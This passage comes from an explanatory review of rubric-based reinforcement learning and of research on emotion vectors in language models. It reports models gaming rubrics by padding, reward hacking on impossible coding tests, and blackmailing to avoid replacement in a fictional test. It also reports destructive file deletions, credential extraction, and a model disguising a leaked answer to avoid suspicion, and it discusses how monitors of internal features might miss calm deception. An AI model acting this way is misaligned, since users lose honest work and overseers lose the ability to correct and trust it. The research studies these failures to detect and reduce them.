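ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost by training on the sum, and coverage also rose. But the model remained far less appropriate than before training. One reason is that ProRubric still adds the groups' scores together, so an answer that failed to recognise the car accident patient's emergency but satisfied the other three groups would receive 174/233, or 75%, of the full reward. Adding material also still raised the reward. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters before training to 9,800 with ProRubric,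 compared with 11,700 with the ordinary sum.

The bottom row is close to a comparison on equal information, because the judge read the same criteria but returned a single score from 1 to 10. It worked as well as ProRubric and much better than adding up separate verdicts. With a model twice the size, appropriateness was 47.6 for the single score, 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the sum. A judge that considers the whole answer can let a missed emergency decide the score, whereas adding up verdicts counts it as one lost item among many.

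Strictness does not seem essential either, since partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing verdicts. Merging all the criteria into one group kept appropriateness at 36.9 but lowered coverage to 33.5. About two thirds of the time, all the model's answers to a prompt earned the same reward, so they provided no training signal.

Other explanations for the fall in appropriateness did poorly:

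- Length: halving the limit on answers made them 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1.
- Weights: tripling the weight of critical criteria and cutting the weight of trivial ones left it at 25.3.
- Judge: a third company's model ranked the different versions in nearly the same order.
- Data: a model that learned by imitating answers from the same rubric collection, each the best of six by rubric score, reached 66.3.

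The imitating model also matched ProRubric's coverage, although it did worse than the untrained model on a medical exam and a science test. The rubric therefore worked well for choosing answers to imitate but badly as a target for reinforcement learning. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model also kept appropriateness high, at 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4.

The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The main judge measured a drop of 28.1 points, but a judge from the same family as the training judge measured only 8.2. The main judge's figure is probably closer to the truth, because that judge agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another.

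The effect also varied by subject. On a measure of appropriateness that applies to any field, training on the sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In medicine, naming an item earned about a third as much as adding real content, so a model could easily raise its score by padding. Science criteria require things like derivations, so a model cannot meet them just by naming an item, but it could still earn points by adding correct material that nobody had requested. The researchers do not know why writing improved.

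The single overall score was less successful in science. It recovered at most 3.2 points there, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

### Qualities that fall as the total rises

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) describes a similar problem in ordinary chat. The researchers sorted the criteria into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. As the total reward rose, communication style stopped improving, and scores on its conciseness criteria fell steadily. The model was listing redundant material to meet more of the other criteria.

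They attribute this partly to rubrics having more criteria for some qualities than for others. Suppose a rubric has eight criteria about facts and two about style, all weighted equally. An answer that meets four factual criteria and both style criteria scores 6/10. One that meets seven factual criteria and neither style criterion scores 7/10, so training favours it.

Their remedy rescales the five dimensions separately, as GDPO does, and then averages them. Late in training, the model trained this way averaged 72.5 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, compared with 67.4 for the model trained on the ordinary sum. It also gained 3.6 and 9.0 points on two science benchmarks. In medicine, where the rubrics were more balanced, the gain was only 1.9 points. Total rubric reward was almost the same under both methods throughout, so the new method had not simply slowed training down.

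Averaging the five dimensions without rescaling them gave 64.8, worse than the ordinary sum. In the example, the style score can only be 0, ½ or 1, so it varies more than the factual score and can dominate the average.

Rescaling criteria can also make rankings worse. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that score each criterion by their confidence that the answer meets it. Such a judge might score answers that mention an ambulance 20 points higher than those that don't, but score a suitable tone only 2 points higher than an unsuitable one. With equal weights, mentioning an ambulance would then count ten times as much as tone. Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same influence. With one judge and dataset, the share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to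 70.3%, partly because stretching a small difference also magnifies the noise around it. They got better rankings by limiting how much any one criterion could contribute to the difference between two answers. These experiments measured how well the reward ranks answers and did not look for gaming.

Xia and colleagues also found that the rubric for a single prompt covered only two to five of the dimensions they had identified. To fill the gaps, they added a reward model trained on overall preferences, but first removed the part of its score that the rubric already predicted. For example, if an answer's rubric scores predict that it should be 1 point above average and the preference model scores it 1.6 points above, the method rescales the remaining 0.6 points and adds only that.

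| Training reward | Arena-Hard score late in training |
|---|---|
| Rubric, ordinary sum | 67.4 |
| Rubric, rescaled dimensions | 72.5 |
| Preference model alone | 77.1 |
| Rubric sum plus preference model | 78.1 |
| Rescaled dimensions plus the new part of the preference score | 79.6 |

A single overall score from a preference model beat the summed rubric by almost ten points on Arena-Hard. The two methods did not have the same information, because the preference model had learned from other data. Arena-Hard also favours a model trained on overall preference, because it measures something close to that. Adding the rubric still helped, as the best combination scored 2.5 points more than the preference model alone.

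### Hiding part of the rubric

A model can also game a rubric by finding a trick that satisfies a criterion every time, such as opening each answer with a tidy list to count as "well-organised". Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, made such tricks less dependable by hiding a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. The reward becomes

reward = weight of the remaining criteria that the answer meets / weight of all the remaining criteria.

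Every answer to the same prompt faces the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between answers stays fair.

Both the training judge and a stronger judge scored the models on questions and rubrics from outside the training set. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

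Late in training, hiding half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science, but the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Hiding 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than hiding none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the model's answers also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because it rewarded the tricks more heavily.

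Repeated criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward tidy formatting and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and hid each group as a unit, which improved the results further.

These findings pose a problem for the compression argument. At each step, a model trained with dropout receives a score based on fewer criteria than usual, yet it games the rubric less. The medical gains are small and come from one training run per setting, but the science gains appeared at all three model sizes. The findings are also modest evidence of better value generalisation, because the test questions were new, though they covered the same subjects as the training questions.

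### Coverage, judging and aggregation

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the worse answers to gaps in the rubric, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes them mainly to the sum. One of its experiments suggests that both are right. The researchers added to every rubric a criterion that asked the model to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Under the sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as when the original criteria were grouped. It rose from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric, and from 36.7 to 44.1 with a single overall score.

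Adding a criterion for the missing quality and changing the aggregation together recovered about 60% of the loss. This was a favourable case, because the new criterion matched almost exactly what the test measured. The judge also applied the criterion badly. A stronger judge reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that had failed it and found about half of the failures unwarranted.

Better judging also helps on its own. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, switching from a weak judge to a strong one reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Better judging may matter even more for a method like ProRubric, because judges often gave credit when part of a multi-part criterion was missing, and every ProRubric group is a multi-part criterion. A judge that overlooks the missing part would award the whole group's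 weight.

Extra dimensions can therefore close a loophole when they cover something the reward had missed and the judge can recognise it. Simply having more dimensions offers little protection, since a single score based on the same medical rubric did better than the sum of its criteria. Only *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and Xia and colleagues compared training on rubric sums with training on one overall score, and the overall score did clearly better in medicine and chat.

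None of these experiments used emotional signals as feedback. Their criteria concerned facts, instructions, medical decisions and style, so any lesson for a fear or disgust channel applies only by analogy. The closest thing to an emotional reward was a bonus for phrases of blessing, one of the flaws that Wang and colleagues gave their judge, and the model learned to include blessings in its answers to medical questions.

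## Emotion representations inside language models

Language models learn about emotions without any emotional reward. A model predicts the next word of a novel, forum argument or letter of complaint more accurately if it can detect whether the writer is furious or relieved. Later training teaches it to play a character, the AI assistant, and it can use what it learned about emotions to predict what that character would do next. Researchers at Anthropic looked for representations of emotion inside its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that they affect how often the model cheats.

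### From stories to vectors

As a language model reads, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at every layer of the network. Many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these lists. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for the directions that match 171 emotion words:

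1. Claude wrote short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 per emotion.
2. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. For each emotion, they averaged over all its stories and subtracted the average across emotions.
4. They removed the directions that varied most in emotionally neutral text, since these probably had little to do with emotion.

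The result is an emotion vector. In a toy network with two activations per token, the activations might average (5, 2) on desperate stories and (1, 2) on stories in general. Subtracting the second average from the first would give a "desperate" vector of (4, 0), and any text that raised the first activation would register as more desperate.

Claude wrote the stories on request, so the vectors might have captured only its clichés. The researchers therefore tested them on a large collection of other documents, where each vector responded most strongly to passages about the corresponding emotion. The vectors also responded to messages that named no emotion, such as one from a user who had just received an eviction notice. In one test, the researchers changed only the dose of Tylenol that a user reported taking. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and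 the "calm" vector less so.

The emotion vectors in Sonnet 4.5 track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant, so the model does not seem to have a lasting mood. Readings taken just before the model replies correlate at 0.87 with readings during the reply, so they predict the reply's tone.

The two largest differences among the vectors are in valence and arousal, as dimensional theories of emotion would predict. The first axis accounts for 26% of the variation and correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The second accounts for 15% and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the emotion words alone might produce a similar pattern. More than half of the variation lies along other axes.

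### Steering a preference

The researchers next tested whether the vectors influence choices. They wrote 64 activities, asked the model to choose one from each of the 4,032 ordered pairs, and converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (r = −0.74).

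The researchers used steering to test whether the vectors caused the preferences. Steering means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs, so that the network processes the text as if the concept were more strongly present. Subtracting the vector has roughly the opposite effect.

They steered the model as it read half of the activities and left the other half alone. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised the activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Under the Elo formula used in chess, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would win about 77% of the time after the increase and 15% after the decrease. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering with a vector closely matched that vector's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

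In this experiment the vectors worked much like a scalar value, in that pleasant emotions made an option more attractive and unpleasant ones made it less attractive. But the model was only stating preferences. Eleos AI Research, an outside group, tested a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found that its reports about which harmless tasks it preferred only weakly predicted which ones it went on to choose. Anthropic published the result in the model's system card in April 2026.

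### Cheating and blackmail

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the Sonnet 4.5 study, describes two behavioural experiments. In the first, the model was given programming tasks in which no honest solution could pass every test. One task was to write a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model's first solution was correct but too slow. The model then noticed that the lists in the tests all shared a mathematical property, and it reward hacked by using a shortcut that worked only for such lists.

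Activation of the "desperate" vector rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. Steering with the "desperate" vector increased cheating, and steering with the "calm" vector reduced it.

Subtracting "calm" also increased cheating, and the model's writing became agitated, with outbursts in capital letters and open speculation about whether it was supposed to cheat. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning stayed composed and methodical, with no sign of desperation in the text.

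In the second test, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time. The released model rarely does.

Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, gives the rates after steering as 72% with "desperate" and zero with "calm". The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, give the same figures but attribute the 72% to raising "desperate" and suppressing "calm" together. Anthropic describes steering with each vector separately, which fits Jeong's version better. Other emotions had less predictable effects:

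| Change to the activations | Effect in the blackmail test |
|---|---|
| Moderately more "angry" | More blackmail |
| Much more "angry" | The model tells the whole company about the affair |
| Less "nervous" | More blackmail |
| More "happy" | Less blackmail |
| More "sad" | Less blackmail |

With strong anger, the model wasted its leverage, so a lower blackmail rate did not mean better behaviour. The result for "nervous" suggests that hesitation had been holding the model back. The last two rows are the original study's results as reported in *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosopher's review of the evidence. Since happiness and sadness both reduced blackmail, pleasantness alone cannot explain the results. Williams adds that the researchers never steered along the valence axis itself.

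Some affect-like states raise reward hacking in a language model and others lower it. A developer who tracked only whether the model's state was pleasant would miss important differences, such as the one between sadness and desperation. However, the researchers changed these states by hand in a model that had already learned its values. They did not reward the model for being calm or compare several emotional rewards with a single reward calculated from the same readings, so the experiments do not show that affect-like feedback would teach better values.

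### When relaxation does harm

The Mythos Preview system card gives a reason not to keep a model calm at all times. Early versions of that model sometimes took destructive actions while programming, such as deleting files without being asked or overwriting another developer's work. Anthropic's researchers cut off records of real sessions just before the destructive step and let the model continue from there.

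Steering with the "peaceful" or "relaxed" vectors made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering with frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did vectors for personality traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist". Without steering, pleasant emotion vectors were also more active than usual before destructive actions. Anthropic suspects that pleasant states push the model to act immediately, while unpleasant ones make it stop and think.

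The two studies used different models and slightly different vectors, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But a developer who rewarded calm in every situation might reduce cheating on impossible tests while making careless deletions more common. The desirable amount of calm depends on the situation, just as the value of salt to a rat depends on whether the rat is short of it.

Another experiment in the system card shows that making a model more alert to danger can backfire. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that finds recurring patterns in activations without starting from a list of words. One of these patterns, or features, represented unsafe and risky code, and it was active in a session where the model tried to extract credentials it needed from the computer's memory.

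Subtracting the feature stopped the search, because the model used only ordinary methods. Adding a moderate amount also stopped it, because the model called the task unsafe and refused to do it. But in some other sessions, adding a little of a feature linked to bad behaviour made that behaviour more likely, and only a larger amount led to refusal.

Anthropic's explanation is that such a feature carries both the idea of the act and a negative judgment of it. In this account, a weak signal evokes the idea, while a strong one triggers the negative judgment. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the risky-code feature were all unpleasant and high in arousal, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". This suggests something like disgust at bad code, but the similarity was only 0.13, where 1 means the same direction.

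### Results from open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's activations, so they have repeated parts of the work on models that anyone can download. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) used all 171 emotions with Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors again detected emotions that the text didn't name, responded to changes in numbers and correlated with the model's preferences. But Hong's accompanying post, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, reports that steering shifted Llama's preferences in the opposite direction from Claude's. A developer can't assume that a vector with the same name will have the same effect in another model.

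Jeong found that steering changed the emotional tone of text in nine small models, the smallest with only 124 million parameters. A separate emotion classifier detected the expected shift in 37 of 40 cases. In Claude, the vectors for opposite emotions such as joy and sadness point in opposing directions, so their similarity is negative. None of the small models had this pattern, and the similarity between "happy" and "sad" was never below 0.32.

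Some of that difference may come from which average each study subtracted. Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average across emotions. Suppose happy stories shift two activations by (3, 1) from neutral and sad stories shift them by (3, −1). The cosine similarity between these shifts is 0.8, because both include whatever emotional stories have in common. Subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are opposites. Other replications that subtracted differently have recovered a clear valence axis in open models, with correlations of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B.

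Neither Hong's report nor Jeong's repeats the blackmail test or the impossible programming tasks, so the findings about misbehaviour still come only from tests on Anthropic's own models.

Emotion can also change how a model responds to feedback. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) tested language models on the four-deck card gambling game that Bechara had used with brain-damaged patients. Anger made the models less sensitive to penalties, and some of them explored less and settled on a strategy sooner. But the emotions did not significantly change how well the models played in the long run.

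### Emotions or situations?

Sofroniew and colleagues describe their findings as "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on those of an emotional person and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. The term does not imply that the model feels anything, but Goldenberg and Gross think it is still too strong. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while. They see no such reorganisation in Claude, where, in their view, an emotion vector influences the next word as any other piece of context would. Since human emotions lack consistent signatures in the brain, they also think a consistent "fear" vector looks more like knowledge of a concept than an emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise concludes that the evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

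These objections matter a great deal for whether Claude has emotions, but less for whether a developer should worry about the "desperate" vector, because adding that vector increased cheating regardless of what it is called.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises a different criticism with more practical consequences. It suggests that the model represents situations, such as having few options left or being observed. Emotion vectors partly line up with these situations because people describe them in emotional language. On this view, activation of the "desperate" vector falls when the model finds a way to cheat because the model is no longer stuck, and this explanation doesn't require an emotion.

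Peiris cites an episode in which Mythos Preview tried to prove an inequality that could not be proved. The "desperate" reading rose during the honest attempts and fell when the model settled for a trivial case. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings then rose as it confidently presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds this hard to reconcile with functional emotions, since the model had achieved nothing. People are often pleased with wrong answers too, so the episode does not settle whether the model has functional emotions, but it does show that a reading of satisfaction would make a poor reward for mathematics.

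Peiris's other evidence is that steering with "desperate" could produce cheating without visible desperation. This is not decisive either, because a desperate person can also cheat quietly. But the two explanations make different predictions about cases where a model misbehaves in a situation that people don't usually describe emotionally, and those cases matter to anyone who wants to use the vectors to warn of misbehavior.

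### Watching for desperation

Anthropic proposes measuring emotion vectors during training and use, so that a spike in desperation or panic can prompt a closer look at what the model is doing. Because desperation might precede many kinds of misbehaviour, this could catch some that a list of forbidden behaviours would miss. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a summary by neuroscientists at Stanford, also suggests that "psychiatric monitoring" of language models could be useful.

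While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored internal features for concepts including deception, reward hacking and distress. It regularly sampled the model's work and flagged any transcript in which a feature was unusually active. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting ones, such as fiction about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying transcripts.

In one case, such monitoring provided information that the result alone did not. The model had to delete some files, but because of a bug it had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, and a reward based on the result would have reinforced it. But as the model considered the plan, a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for ignoring a restriction it represented as moral could encourage other bad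 behaviour.

Signs of negative affect also helped Anthropic find and fix badly framed training tasks. In one extreme case, the model tried a tool 847 times and it never returned anything. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, and the "desperate" vector rose as the model's workarounds became more unusual. Fixing such a task removes an incentive to cheat without requiring the model to feel, or appear to feel, any particular way.

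The main doubt is whether an alarm based on emotion readings would detect calm, deliberate deception. In a rare episode, an early version of Mythos Preview accidentally saw an answer it was not supposed to look up. It submitted the answer but widened the margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active at the time. The system card does not give emotion readings for this episode, and Peiris proposes taking them. If they showed no change, a monitor that tracked only desperation would have missed one of the most worrying things the model did.

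### Training on the readings

A developer could also put an emotion reading into the reward, for example by deducting points whenever the "desperate" reading rises. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic sometimes fixed problems that monitoring revealed, but it never used feature activations directly as a training signal.

The closest experiment is a Stanford student project on sycophancy. In *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, Carneiro compared a sycophancy vector in the model's activations with the score a second language model gave after reading each reply. The two measures often disagreed about the same replies, and a reward that combined them in the simplest way did not remove the disagreement. Adding a signal from the activations to the reward therefore does not guarantee that a model's text and activations will change together.

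Ordinary scalar rewards can also engage affect-like representations. Williams describes an experiment in which Han and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to navigate a text maze, rewarding it for stepping on one emoji and penalising it for stepping on another. In the trained model, the activations for the two outcomes pointed in nearly opposite directions along a single axis. The same axis also tracked whether the model was succeeding at unrelated tasks, such as mathematics problems. Steering the model towards the penalised end made it less confident, more likely to refuse requests and more negative in its wording.

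Steering had the same effects in models that had never seen the maze, so Han and colleagues concluded that training had used an existing axis. This is modest evidence against the idea that designers need emotional channels to give a model a general sense of good and bad outcomes, since a scalar reward was enough to engage the axis. But the axis had a similarity of only 0.12 with the valence axis of the emotion vectors, and it seems to track how well the model is doing at its task, which could be a harmful one such as fraud.

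Training on emotional readings is also risky. Anthropic warns that a model penalized for showing distress may learn to hide it while the underlying representation still affects what it does. Anthropic fears that this would be learned deception and could spread to other matters. Penalizing the internal reading instead of the text would not clearly be safer, because the model might learn to represent the same state in a direction the vector does not cover, much as the tea robot could use the corner its ceiling camera misses.

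When steered toward "desperate", the model cheated while its writing stayed composed, which shows that a state can influence behaviour without appearing in the text, although the researchers had produced that state artificially. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) reports a similar result. Models instructed not to mention a concept avoided the words, but the researchers could still recover the concept from the activations, and it still shaped what the models wrote. The warning predicts that training a model to hide an emotion would make it more deceptive in general, and neither experiment tested this.

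Anthropic would prefer models to express such states openly. It also suggests adding more examples to the pretraining data of people who stay composed under pressure and are warm while keeping their boundaries. A model might then associate a failed test with trying another approach, or with admitting that the task is impossible, before any reward has taught it to hide how badly things are going.
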